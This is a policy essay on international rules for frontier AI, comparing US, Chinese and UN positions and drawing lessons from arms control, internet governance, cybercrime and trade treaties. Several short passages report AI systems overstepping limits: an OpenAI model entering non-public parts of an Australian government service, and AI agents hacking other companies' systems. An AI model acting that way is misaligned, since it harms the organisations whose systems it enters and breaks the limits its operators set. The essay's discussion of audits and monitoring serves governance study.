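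Third countries may also refuse rules they had no part in making. France and China, which both had nuclear weapons by the time the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature, did not join it until 1992, and India has never joined. A bilateral AI channel could also leave out the country an incident affects. OpenAI disclosed that one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health insurance statistics in June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise. A channel between Washington and Beijing would not ensure that Australia heard about such an incident promptly.

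China rejects the idea that the two powers should decide alone. In September, a reporter asked its foreign ministry whether the dialogue with the United States would be a sufficient framework for global AI governance. The spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, welcomed the dialogue but said China wanted the UN to remain the "main channel", according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

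The nuclear precedent suggests that the need for other countries' support can affect the terms of an agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union had settled the central bargain between themselves, but they needed other countries' signatures. Countries without nuclear weapons could therefore use the Geneva committee and the UN General Assembly, where they had a voice, to strengthen the joint draft. They won firmer promises of access to peaceful nuclear technology and a commitment by the nuclear powers to negotiate on disarmament.

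## The view that binding global rules should not be sought

The Trump administration does not consider a binding agreement on frontier AI worth having, at least when an international body would make the rules. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council on 24 September 2025, "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control", according to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*. He argued that broad regulation concentrates power, stifles innovation and makes it more likely that someone will use AI "for tyranny and conquest", according to the transcript, the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025).

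This view rests on a claim about accountability, that American voters can remove a president who writes a bad AI rule but cannot remove a UN official. The Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI*, a sympathetic commentary, took Kratsios's main point to be that the UN will not dictate American policy.

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the administration made countering Chinese influence in international bodies a policy aim. It complained of burdensome regulation, vague codes of conduct, and Chinese companies' attempts to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. In February 2026 Kratsios went further than he had at the UN and rejected global governance of AI altogether, as AFP's *U.S. ‘totally’ rejects global AI governance* (2026) reported from New Delhi. By September American officials were planning to press G20 members not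 to create new AI oversight bodies, according to Stan's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (2026). That would put Washington at odds with any version of Britain's Manchester Compact that needed a new institution.

President Trump's own position in November was a little softer. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) reports that he told Asia-Pacific leaders in China AI's risks need careful management, but the United States would resist measures holding the technology back.

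The strength of the case against binding global rules depends partly on how large the risks are. CSIS links the American stance to doubt that AI is dangerous enough to justify such rules, and Kratsios called existential risk an ideological fixation. But someone who fears a catastrophe could still accept the four arguments that follow.

### Rules that fix the wrong limit

Negotiators who write a treaty early in a technology's development have to guess which features will prove dangerous, and they may guess wrong. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union froze their numbers of long-range missile launchers. They did not limit warheads, and both countries went on fitting several to a single missile, so their arsenals grew under the freeze.

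A cap on computing power could fail in a similar way. Suppose that every year better methods halve the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability. Five years after states set a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP, a developer could stay within it and still train a model that would have needed 3.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the start. The cap might also block a large but harmless scientific model.

Governments can correct their own rules more easily than they can correct a treaty. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. If the threshold had been in a treaty, changing it would have required other countries' consent. However, the reporting rule ended because the president changed, not because anyone had learned that the threshold was wrong. Rival governments also have little reason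 to restrain themselves in response to a rule that one government can revoke so quickly.

Much of this objection is about rigidity, and drafters can reduce that. A revision clause commits the parties to reconsider a rule at a set time, and a sunset clause makes it expire unless they renew it. Suppose a good limit is worth 1 a year and a bad one costs 0.5 a year, over ten years. States that act now have a 40% chance of choosing a good limit, and states that wait two years have an 80% chance. The expected values are:

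- acting now with no revision: 10 × (0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 0.5) = 1
- waiting two years: 8 × (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 0.5) = 5.6
- acting now and revising after two years: 2 × 0.1 + 5.6 = 5.8

Waiting is far better than a rigid early rule, but slightly worse than an early rule that states can revise. If a disaster in the first two years would be permanent, the case for acting early is stronger than these figures suggest.

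The calculation assumes that revising a treaty later will be as easy as writing a new one then. Revision may be harder, because a country that benefits from the old limit can refuse to change it. The launcher freeze was set to last only five years. In 1979 the two governments signed a treaty that did limit missiles with several warheads, but the US Senate never approved it. A sunset clause helps because a country that blocks revision also loses the old limit, but a failed negotiation can then leave no limit at all.

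### Treaties that only one side keeps

Another argument is that open societies keep their treaties while closed ones cheat. The usual example is the Soviet biological weapons programme. In April 1972, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons. It took effect in 1975.

The Soviet government expanded its programme anyway through Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian organization, and the programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, twenty years after the signing.

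An American company would find it harder to hide a breach for so long, because employees talk to journalists and can go to court. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) recounts how *The New York Times* revealed in September 2026 that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Suppose outsiders have a 90% chance each year of discovering a breach in an open country and a 20% chance in a closed one. On average, the breach would stay hidden for about 1.1 years in the open country and five in the closed one, and five years of secret work could decide a race to build frontier AI.

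The Soviet case is good evidence against treaties without inspection. The convention had no inspectors, and a country that suspected a breach could only complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. But President Nixon had ended the American offensive programme in 1969, before the convention existed, so the Soviet Union could have gained the same advantage without it.

Inspection might also have weakened one motive for cheating. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, later said he had believed the United States was hiding its own programme until he visited American sites in 1991. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles did provide for inspectors, who confirmed the two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991. The treaty did not prevent every later breach, but the United States stayed in it for five years after first publicly accusing Russia of violating it.

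AI developers' work may be harder to inspect than missiles. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention, arguing that inspectors would miss violations while exposing defence work and company secrets. A model's weights and training methods are secrets of the same kind, so the objection is serious for any AI rule that inspectors could not check without seeing them. It may apply differently to rules on testing and rules on computing power.

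### Censorship as safety

Authoritarian governments might also use a global body to present control of information as AI safety. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values". If a treaty required "safe" AI without defining the word, the Chinese government could describe political censorship as compliance.

The Security Council debate of 2025 gives this worry some support. Russia's representative listed influence on public opinion among AI's dangers. Algeria's foreign minister suggested that the UN's convention on cybercrime could provide a legal basis for states' sovereignty over their data. But concern about information extended beyond authoritarian governments. Panama's foreign minister called AI-generated disinformation a direct threat to peace, and the Secretary-General made the integrity of information one of his four priorities. A universal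 negotiation would therefore have trouble avoiding the subject of speech.

The best protection against censors using a treaty to justify their controls is a narrow scope. The treaty could cover only whether a model can break into computer networks, escape its operators' control or help someone build a biological weapon, and it could explicitly exclude political content. These limits would leave censors much less to cite. China already regulates what chatbots say about politics without a treaty, so refusing to sign one would not loosen its controls at home.

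Staying away also has a disadvantage, because the remaining governments write the text. The Action Plan recommended using American influence in international bodies to resist authoritarian governments. That advice is hard to reconcile with the American votes against the UN's AI processes.

### The White House Accord

The argument from speed is that governments and companies can act at home while diplomats are still negotiating. California took less than nine months in 2025 to pass a law requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report critical incidents. The EU AI Act, however, took more than three years from proposal to entry into force.

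Voluntary commitments can be faster still. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) says the signing came amid growing pressure on the administration, after OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems.

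webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes much of the text, which describes four layers of controls. On 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force set dates for them. The table combines the accord with the dates in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* and in Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

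| Each company's commitment | Date |
|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour, including hacking and biological and chemical threats | Roadmap by 31 December 2026; minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| An internal team to check that the controls work | 31 December 2026 |
| An independent external auditor | Hired by 31 December 2026; no date for completing an audit |
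| An independent committee of the board to oversee the rest | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The first deadline falls 93 days after the signing, far less time than even the landmine convention needed. If the companies meet the deadlines, they will have auditors in place before the UN's second Dialogue on AI opens. An international agreement could later build on what those auditors learn.

A company that misses a deadline faces no set penalty. CCTV's *多家美科技企业签署人工智能安全自律协议* (2026), a report by China's state broadcaster, notes that the accord has no enforcement mechanism, and Trump called it only "morally binding". *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that in October the task force told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The accord gives the task force no sanction to back up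 that warning. The Federal Trade Commission can sue companies that deceive consumers and might argue that a broken public promise was deceptive, but that is an indirect way to enforce a safety rule.

The companies also write their own minimum standards and hire their own auditors. An auditor could truthfully report that a company's controls worked as intended even if the company had set its standards too low.

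Congress could make the commitments mandatory, and the signatories wrote that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps". Basu reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, praised the companies for accepting responsibility.

A separate arrangement, created by an order in June, lets security agencies see some models before release but gives the government no power to block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). Three months later, a coalition of advocacy groups was still asking the administration to publish the framework for these reviews, in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). Foreign governments could hardly rely on the reviews without having seen the rules.

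### Risks that cross borders

Even a strict American law would not bind a Chinese developer, so it could not end the race between the two countries. The accord also gives foreign governments no right to hear about an incident that affects them. Axios (2025) warned that the United States might have no part in any global agreement on handling AI disasters.

The administration does have an international strategy, which is to export American AI. Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States would help its partners build their own AI systems with American technology. CSIS describes a July 2025 executive order that aims for worldwide adoption of American technology, standards and governance models. Exports could spread good safety practices to many countries faster than a treaty would. But they would not reach the country whose restraint matters most to Washington, a competitor that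 builds its own models.

### Any treaty, or only a universal one

A treaty can set the wrong limit no matter where it is negotiated, although two governments can usually correct a mistake more easily than 193 can. Secret cheating is also a problem in any treaty that includes a closed state. It matters most in a treaty between the United States and China, where cheating could give one side a decisive lead, and least in a club of democracies.

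The objection about censorship applies mainly to universal venues with broad mandates, where many governments can add subjects to the agenda. Negotiations usually slow down as membership grows, though two rivals can also hold out for years over terms. Whether the fear of centralized control is justified depends on the institution's powers. If the United States helped write a treaty, ratified it through the Senate and could leave after giving notice, no international body would be making American policy.

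In his speech, Kratsios attacked international bodies but praised "the prudence and cooperation of statesmen", which leaves room for a treaty of that kind. A year later the administration agreed to an AI dialogue with China, so its rejection of global governance does not rule out a narrow agreement with Beijing. The administration's domestic policy may be the greater obstacle, because a treaty on testing would require Washington to make American companies submit to tests, and Trump was still opposing strict regulation in November.

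## Do split negotiations merge again? Evidence from internet governance

People who think rival venues block agreement expect a split to last and leave weak rules on both sides, while those who think rival venues help expect the two sides to reunite around a text both can accept. Three cases from internet governance can test these expectations. In each, the United States and its allies opposed Russia and China, and enough years have passed to see what followed.

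Such disputes can end well with the rivals returning to one process, agreeing on a binding text, or changing their behavior. Any of these can happen without the other two.

The cases can also test a prediction by Joseph Nye, an American political scientist. In *The Regime Complex for Managing Global Cyber Activities* (2014), Nye compared the rules on subjects such as crime, espionage and internet addresses. He looked at how coherent the rules were, how many actors had accepted them, what mix of governments and private bodies took part, and how well they complied. The subjects differed so much that he thought a single regime unlikely "any time soon". According to IT-Online's summary of the paper, he expected governance to come mainly from cooperation among like-minded states.

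### One conference, two treaties

The International Telecommunication Regulations are a treaty on how countries carry each other's international calls and pay for them. Governments agreed on the treaty in 1988. In December 2012, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecoms agency, hosted a conference in Dubai to update it. ITU's *Conference concludes in Dubai* (2012) counts 151 member states in attendance and 89 signatures on the new text. The conference chairman said that 55 countries did not sign, according to Naharnet's *89 ITU Members Sign Controversial U.N. Telecom Treaty* (2012).

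In the main dispute, Russia, China and several Arab states wanted governments to have more say over the internet, while the United States and its allies wanted to leave it mostly to the companies, engineers and private bodies that already ran it. A late compromise put the subject into a non-binding resolution attached to the treaty. eWeek's *WCIT Treaty Talks End in Dubai With Walkout of U.S., Allies* reports that the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada still refused to sign, because they objected to late wording that would extend the regulations to the internet. ITU conferences usually decide by consensus, but on the second-to-last day Iran had worsened the dispute by forcing a vote on a clause about states' right of access to telecommunications, which passed by 77 to 33.

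The new treaty took effect in January 2015. It binds only the states that accepted it, and the old one still governs their dealings with the rest, as Caribbean Telecommunications Union's *The International Telecommunication Regulations* (2025) explains. Three expert groups have since met 16 times to consider what to do about the two versions. ITU's *Final Report of the Expert Group on ITRs* (2026) records that members still disagreed, with some wanting one treaty for everyone and others seeing no practical problem in having two. A 2022 contribution to an earlier group, which ITU published with the group's papers, recommended leaving both versions alone because a third was unlikely to win consensus. ITU's four-yearly conference ended in November 2026 with ITU's role in internet governance still unresolved, according to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity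 and AI Standards*.

Fourteen years after Dubai, governments still meet in one process but have two binding texts. Neither text seems to have changed behaviour much. A survey by European governments found no operators in their region that used the regulations, since companies there rely on commercial contracts. A survey by Russia and its neighbours found that operators in their region do use them, partly through references in commercial contracts. Each survey supported the position of the governments that ran it, so the first may understate use and the second may overstate it.

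The Dubai case supports the prediction that splits last. It is a poor argument for a single venue, however, because the governments there already shared one and still split. As in the hold-out game, 55 governments had a tolerable alternative, in this case the 1988 rules. The split also did little damage, because private contracts could replace most of the treaty's functions. Companies could not replace a limit on computing power in the same way, because the limit would restrain the companies themselves.

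### Two cyber-security groups become one

The second dispute concerned what governments may do to each other's computer networks. The UN had discussed this in small groups of government experts since 2004. In 2015 one group agreed on 11 voluntary norms, including one that states should not damage each other's critical infrastructure. The next group failed to agree in 2017, partly over how international law applies to cyberattacks.

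In December 2018 the General Assembly created two groups on the same subject. Russia sponsored a group open to all UN members, which the Assembly approved by 119 votes to 46, with 14 abstentions. The United States sponsored a group of 25 experts, which passed by 138 to 12, with 16 abstentions. Many countries must have voted for both, because the two groups received 257 votes in favor and the UN has only 193 members. This was an early sign that most governments did not want to choose between them.

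Both groups reported by consensus in 2021, the open group in March and the experts in May. Several things made consensus easier. Both groups started from the 2015 norms, so neither had to write its rules from nothing. The 25 governments in the expert group could also attend the open one, so they knew what its report would contain. The open group's chair moved the most disputed proposals out of the report and into a summary issued under his own name. Above all, neither report created a legal obligation, so a government that blocked one would have gained little and been blamed for the failure.

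The negotiations merged partly because Russia had already secured a second open group before the first had finished. It won the vote to create the group in December 2020, with the United States voting against, and the group was to run until 2025. A year later the two countries jointly sponsored a resolution that endorsed the reports of the first open group and the expert group and supported the new open group. Nobody renewed the expert group.

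France, Egypt and others had meanwhile proposed a permanent body, and governments argued for several years about its design. On 11 July 2025 the second open group agreed by consensus to set one up, known for short as the Global Mechanism. Meyer (2026), in *Global Cyber Security*, calls it the first permanent UN mechanism on the subject.

In March 2026 Iran and Russia asked for changes to the Global Mechanism's agenda, and its organizational session ended without agreement on the agenda or on who would help run its working groups, according to Digital Watch's *3rd meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism*. Global Partners Digital (2026), which campaigns for human rights online, warned that the consensus rule could stall the new body as it had frustrated the old one. The Mechanism still held its first full session from 20 to 24 July, more than seven years after the split,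 and discussed threats, norms, law, confidence-building and help for poorer countries. Its two thematic groups were due to meet from 7 December, according to the schedule from UNODA, the UN's disarmament office.

Governments have returned to one process, but without a binding text. NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), a Russian account of the July session, stresses Russia's call for legally binding agreements. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that the United States still opposes binding cyber treaties but accepts that existing international law applies. The two governments had the same disagreement when they sat in separate groups.

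There is some evidence that governments have changed their behaviour, but only on small matters. They have set up a directory of contacts for use in a cyber incident, which resembles the US–China channel for AI incidents. The record on the norms themselves is bad. In February 2022, less than a year after Russia joined the consensus on the open group's report, a cyberattack disabled satellite modems in Ukraine and other European countries an hour before Russia invaded Ukraine. The United States, Britain and the European Union blamed Russia for the attack.

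### Two cybercrime treaties

Cybercrime is the best evidence for expecting rivals to converge, because both sides helped write a binding text. The Council of Europe had opened an earlier treaty, the Budapest Convention, for signature in 2001. Its parties must outlaw offences such as hacking and computer fraud, give their police powers to secure electronic evidence, and help each other's investigations. Countries outside Europe can join by invitation. Russia never joined, even while it belonged to the Council. It objected mainly to a clause that lets investigators in one country obtain some data stored in another without asking the second country's government.

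Russia proposed a UN cybercrime treaty as an alternative to the Budapest Convention. In December 2019, the General Assembly voted 79 to 60, with 33 abstentions, to start negotiations. Opponents feared the new treaty would displace the Budapest Convention and help governments police speech.

In 2021 the Assembly changed the bargaining by adopting a Brazilian amendment that required a two-thirds majority for decisions of substance if consensus failed. Russia's side had won 79 of the 139 votes cast for or against in 2019, or 57%. Even with all 33 abstaining countries, it would have had only 112 of 172, or 65%. It therefore could not impose a text without winning over some of its opponents. Those opponents had a reason to stay and negotiate because they could probably block what they disliked.

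The resulting convention was much narrower than Russia's proposal. Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’* reports that Moscow also wanted to cover "subversion" and "discrediting the authorities", but got a convention on hacking and fraud. Many of its core offences follow the Budapest model. The Assembly adopted it without a vote on 24 December 2024, and 72 states, including Russia, China, Britain, France and Australia, signed it when it opened in Hanoi in October 2025. India, Germany and Canada signed in 2026.

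On 4 December 2026, the UN Cybercrime Convention had 96 signatories but only three of the 40 ratifications it needs to take effect (Propp, 2026, *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*). The Budapest Convention needed only five ratifications and still took more than two and a half years to take effect. The three countries that have ratified the UN convention, Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam, all rejected the clause that would let another party take a dispute to the International Court of Justice, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*. Qatar also exempted itself from the articles on child sexual abuse material, grooming and the sharing of intimate images without consent. Russia planned to send the convention to its parliament by the end of 2026, also with reservations.

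The United States joined the consensus on the UN cybercrime treaty in 2024 but has not signed it. In 2025 the State Department said only that it "continues to review the treaty", according to SC Media's *US absence from UN cybercrime treaty praised by groups over privacy abuse*. FDD (2025), a hawkish Washington think tank, urged the government to stay out and promote the Budapest Convention instead.

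Formally, the two sides converged on a text but not on a single regime, because both treaties remain open. The competition does not seem to have hurt the older one. The Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026) lists 82 parties in June 2026. At least 13 countries joined between December 2023 and May 2026, while governments were negotiating and signing its rival. Five of the 13 (Côte d'Ivoire, Ecuador, Fiji, Papua New Guinea and Rwanda) have also signed the UN convention. This is evidence against the fear that a new venue must draw members away from an old one, although these two treaties have similar requirements and joining both takes little extra effort.

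The UN convention is not yet in force, so it cannot have changed much behaviour as law. The case that Budapest has done so is stronger. CADE's *Council of Europe report shows near-global adoption of cybercrime laws* reports that 54% of states had specific powers for securing electronic evidence broadly in place by the end of 2025. However, the figure comes from the Council of Europe, which promotes the treaty, and many countries would have updated their laws anyway as crime moved online. The club of like-minded states still supplied the model that others copied, which is close to what Nye expected. He was less right about a global agreement, since a near-universal negotiation did produce one on cybercrime.

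### Evidence requests and human rights

The main criticism of the UN convention is that it could help governments pursue their critics abroad. Countries can use it to share electronic evidence of any "serious crime", meaning any offence with a maximum sentence of at least four years in prison. A government whose laws set such a sentence for insulting the president could therefore ask another country for a journalist's messages. In July 2024 the United States and 40 other states warned that the convention could be misused for "domestic and transnational repression", according to The Record's *State Department*. Katitza Rodriguez of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told SC Media that it creates "expansive cross-border surveillance and data sharing channels".

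Defenders answer that the text forbids reading its provisions as permission to suppress human rights and lets a government refuse a request if it believes the aim is to punish someone for political opinions. During the final negotiations, Iran asked to delete the general human rights clause and lost by 102 votes to 23. *Former cyber diplomat Lewis pushes back on stakeholder concerns* (Beard, 2025) reports that James Lewis, a former American diplomat, called the concerns unsubstantiated because of these protections and urged the United States to ratify. The Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime notes that many signatories see the convention as a chance to improve cooperation and build their own capacity.

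These protections work when the country that holds the data is willing to refuse. They don't protect a critic whose data are in a country where the government sympathizes with the request, though the two governments could exchange data without a UN treaty. The more serious new risk is probably that an official in a democracy approves a request without recognizing its political purpose.

The negotiations are also continuing. The UN will meet in January 2027 to consider a supplementary protocol, and Russia and China have submitted proposals. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) describes Russia's as the broader of the two. Russia's proposal covers extremism, offences involving historical content and the criminal use of AI, and would extend electronic surveillance. China's would criminalize the deliberate use of AI to spread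 false information. The proposals would thus bring back much of what Russia failed to get in 2024. The European Union, Britain and Norway want evidence of a gap before anyone writes new offences. Governments still have not agreed on how campaign groups may take part in meetings of the convention's parties, after failing to reach consensus in January 2026.

The protocol could become another venue for AI rules, though they would cover how criminals use AI, not how developers test it. The cybercrime talks produced a binding text and the cyber-security talks did not, perhaps because a cybercrime treaty mainly restrains private criminals, whom nearly every government wants to catch, while binding rules on cyberattacks would restrain governments' own hackers. An agreement to limit frontier AI looks more like the rules on cyberattacks, because it would restrain companies that Washington and Beijing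 both regard as national assets.

### Comparing the votes of 2019 and 2026

The Second Committee's 79 to 57 vote in November 2026 on Russia's AI draft closely resembles the Assembly's 79 to 60 vote on cybercrime. In both, Russia proposed the text, most Western governments opposed it, and developing countries supplied much of the majority. The cybercrime vote led to consensus five years later, so one might expect the same for AI.

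The match in the numbers is partly a coincidence, because the 2019 figure comes from the full Assembly and the 2026 figure from a committee. The committee vote on the cybercrime text was 88 to 58. The 2019 resolution also started work on a treaty, which the AI draft would not do. China co-sponsored the cybercrime resolution but not the AI draft.

Unlike the cybercrime negotiators, who could borrow from a treaty that had been in force for 15 years, negotiators of a frontier AI agreement would have no comparable model. The two-thirds rule also protected the losing side in the cybercrime negotiations, and the AI processes have no similar protection for a treaty. The cybercrime case shows that a hostile vote need not end in permanent division. It is weak evidence of how likely convergence is, because one comparable success cannot establish a rate, and the Dubai negotiations did not converge after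 a contested vote.

### What would settle the dispute

The cybercrime convention could soon provide better evidence. If 40 countries from both camps ratify it and then answer each other's requests, that would be a clear exception to the view that splits leave empty rules. The useful measure would be whether a larger share of requests between rival governments produces evidence than before the treaty. If ratifications stall, or governments answer only requests from friendly governments, the consensus of 2024 will have changed little. The January meeting on the protocol is an earlier test of whether the agreement on a narrow scope holds.

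The 2027 consultations on AI will show whether governments that split in the Second Committee can agree on common understandings. But even a unanimous text would only repeat what the cyber-security groups achieved in 2021. It would be stronger evidence if the United States and China, in a merged process, accepted a binding limit on something each wanted to keep doing, which did not happen in any of the three internet cases.

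## Can powerful states write rules in one venue and bring others in? Evidence from trade

Both camps helped write the cybercrime convention, but powerful states can also write rules without their rivals and press them to join later. If this worked for frontier AI, the United States and its allies could start without China, and a split between venues might be a step towards a wider agreement. Otherwise, rules written by one group would bind only countries that already wanted them. A treaty cannot bind a state that has not accepted it, so the dispute is about what could make an unwilling state accept.

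Powerful states famously brought others into the World Trade Organization's rules on patents and other intellectual property, but a recent attempt to do the same with the organization's agreement on electronic commerce has struggled.

### How patent rules moved into trade law

In the early 1980s, governments tried to revise the main patent treaty at the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a UN agency. Developing countries wanted more freedom to let local companies use foreign inventions, while rich countries wanted stronger protection, and the two sides could not agree. The existing treaty was weak because it let each country decide what could be patented. Many countries, including India and Brazil, did not grant patents on medicines themselves.

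American drug, software and entertainment companies then pressed for a move to the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the treaty that governed most trade before the WTO. Governments put intellectual property on the agenda of the Uruguay Round in 1986. India and Brazil argued that the trade talks should deal only with counterfeit goods and leave the rest to WIPO, but they gave way in 1989.

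By then the United States was applying pressure outside the talks. Section 301 of its trade law allowed it to restrict imports from countries it judged to be treating American business unfairly, and in 1984 Congress made clear that unfair treatment included weak patent protection. In 1988 the United States put 100% tariffs on about $39 million of Brazilian goods because Brazil did not grant drug patents. It lifted them in 1990, after Brazil promised to change its law. GRAIN's *Negotiating IPR between coercion and dialogue part two*, a critical account, argues that developing countries had no alternatives left, because a country that refused to negotiate in the GATT would have faced the United States alone.

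The last step was to make the results a single package. In the previous round, countries could choose which side agreements to sign. This time a country had to accept everything, including the Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights (TRIPS), to join the new WTO. The United States and the European Community also withdrew from the old GATT after joining the WTO, so a country that rejected the package would have lost its treaty right to low tariffs in the world's two largest markets.

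TRIPS took effect in January 1995. It requires WTO members to grant patents lasting at least 20 years from the filing date in nearly all fields of technology, including medicines. If a WTO panel finds that a country has broken the rules and the country doesn't comply, the complaining government can get permission to raise tariffs against it.

TRIPS gave developing countries until 2005 to introduce drug patents, but in the meantime they had to accept applications and keep them on file. The United States complained that India had no proper system for doing this, and won in 1997. India, which had led the opposition to the rules, changed its law in 1999 to comply and began granting patents on medicines in 2005. *The rise and rule of a trade-based strategy* (Sell, 2010) describes the domestic changes that TRIPS required as "profound and costly".

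### Joining without gaining

In *Ruling the World* (2000), the political scientist Lloyd Gruber argued that some states join agreements that leave them worse off than they were before. In his account, they stay because the other members have "go-it-alone power" and would go on benefiting if the losers left.

Suppose a country values the status quo at 5 and membership of a new agreement at 4, so it would prefer that the agreement not exist. Once other states go ahead, the status quo is gone and staying out is worth only 2. The country then joins without being threatened, because membership is better than staying out, even though it is worse off than before the agreement.

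Gruber's main cases are European monetary union and the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA). In the NAFTA case, the United States and Canada had already agreed on free trade in 1988, which threatened to draw trade and investment away from Mexico. Mexico's later decision to join does not show that it preferred North American free trade to the situation before 1988.

The argument is hard to test because a signature looks the same whether a government gained or only avoided a larger loss. In *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis?*, Rosecrance praised Gruber's insight into why states join but disagreed with his explanation for the growing number and strength of institutions. TRIPS only partly fits the argument. American tariffs on Brazil were an active threat, not just a side effect of other states going ahead, and the Uruguay package also promised developing countries better access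 for their textiles and farm goods. Some of these countries may have gained overall while losing on patents.

### Contesting the rules afterwards

Developing countries and campaign groups reopened the issue of intellectual property in bodies that dealt with biodiversity, plant genetic resources, public health and human rights, where more members shared their concerns. Some of these efforts led to new treaties, and others to non-binding declarations or new interpretations of existing agreements. The 2001 treaty on plant genetic resources, for instance, restricts patent claims on seeds that breeders receive from a shared international pool.

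The campaign on medicines returned to the WTO and won the public health exception in the Doha Declaration of 2001. A further decision in 2003 let countries make cheap copies of patented drugs for export to countries that could not produce their own. In the decision's first two decades, only Rwanda received medicines this way, importing HIV drugs from Canada in 2008 and 2009.

The basic rules of TRIPS survived all this, so the powerful states kept most of what they had won. But pressure had made other countries comply without producing agreement on what the rules were for, and those countries spent years looking for ways to loosen them. A state that signed a frontier AI treaty under pressure might also try to loosen its rules, and WAICO or the UN could give it a forum for trying. Loosening a patent rule may save lives, but a government that loosened a limit on dangerous models, even briefly,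 could expose other countries to harm.

### The electronic commerce agreement

The method has been much harder to repeat at the WTO. In December 2017, 71 members began exploring rules for digital trade, after attempts to negotiate among all members had failed. China joined the talks in 2019. The resulting agreement covers topics such as electronic signatures, paperless customs forms, spam and consumer protection. It also bans customs duties on electronic transmissions, which include downloaded software and films.

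The United States supported the negotiations early on but later drew back. *Electronic Commerce and the World Trade Organization* (Jose and Kaukab, 2025) reports that it withdrew its proposals on data in October 2023, and the negotiators then dropped the subject. In July 2024, 82 of the 91 participants endorsed a nearly final text, but the United States did not. It appears to have wanted a security exception that no other country could challenge at the WTO.

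In February 2025, 71 members asked to add the agreement to WTO law, a step that requires every member's consent. Bangladesh, Brazil, India, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa and Türkiye objected. According to Jose and Kaukab, Brazil, Indonesia and Türkiye had taken part in the talks and disliked some of the terms, including the permanent ban on duties and the weak provisions on development. India worried about the effect on the WTO's own work programme on electronic commerce, and Bangladesh worried that the organization would neglect subjects such as agriculture. The same seven objected again that December, according to Third World Network, a research and campaign group.

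WTO ministers met in Yaoundé, Cameroon, from 26 to 29 March 2026 and did not resolve the dispute. They also failed to renew a temporary ban on customs duties on electronic transmissions, which had covered all members since 1998. USTR's *WTO General Council Meeting Statements Made by United States Ambassador* (2026) says that 164 members supported a compromise to extend the ban to the end of 2030, and two did not.

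The agreement's supporters decided to go ahead by themselves. Under their *Declaration on Interim Arrangements for the Agreement on Electronic Commerce* (WTO, 2026), the agreement is to take effect among those that accept it, with its own system for settling disputes, while supporters keep trying to bring it into WTO law. The World Economic Forum's *MC14 in Yaoundé* (2026) counts 66 participants, which account for about 70% of world trade. Official European documents give a count of 67, apparently because they include the European Union as well as its 27 member states.

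The agreement needs 45 acceptances. The EU's counts as 27, so 18 more from the other 39 participants would be enough. Participants hope to reach 45 by mid-2027, according to Omnitrans' *WTO members are working to bring an E-Commerce agreement into force* (2026). The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision on the conclusion of the Agreement* (2026) started the EU's approval process in July. Switzerland is consulting on the agreement until 28 January 2027 (Ziegler, *WTO*, 2026).

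The United States has questioned even this arrangement. Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026) reports that the US told other members in July that the text was not a WTO agreement, while China and Singapore defended the interim plan. The blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026) reports that in October the US argued that the WTO's director-general had no authority to receive the acceptances, and that the EU disagreed.

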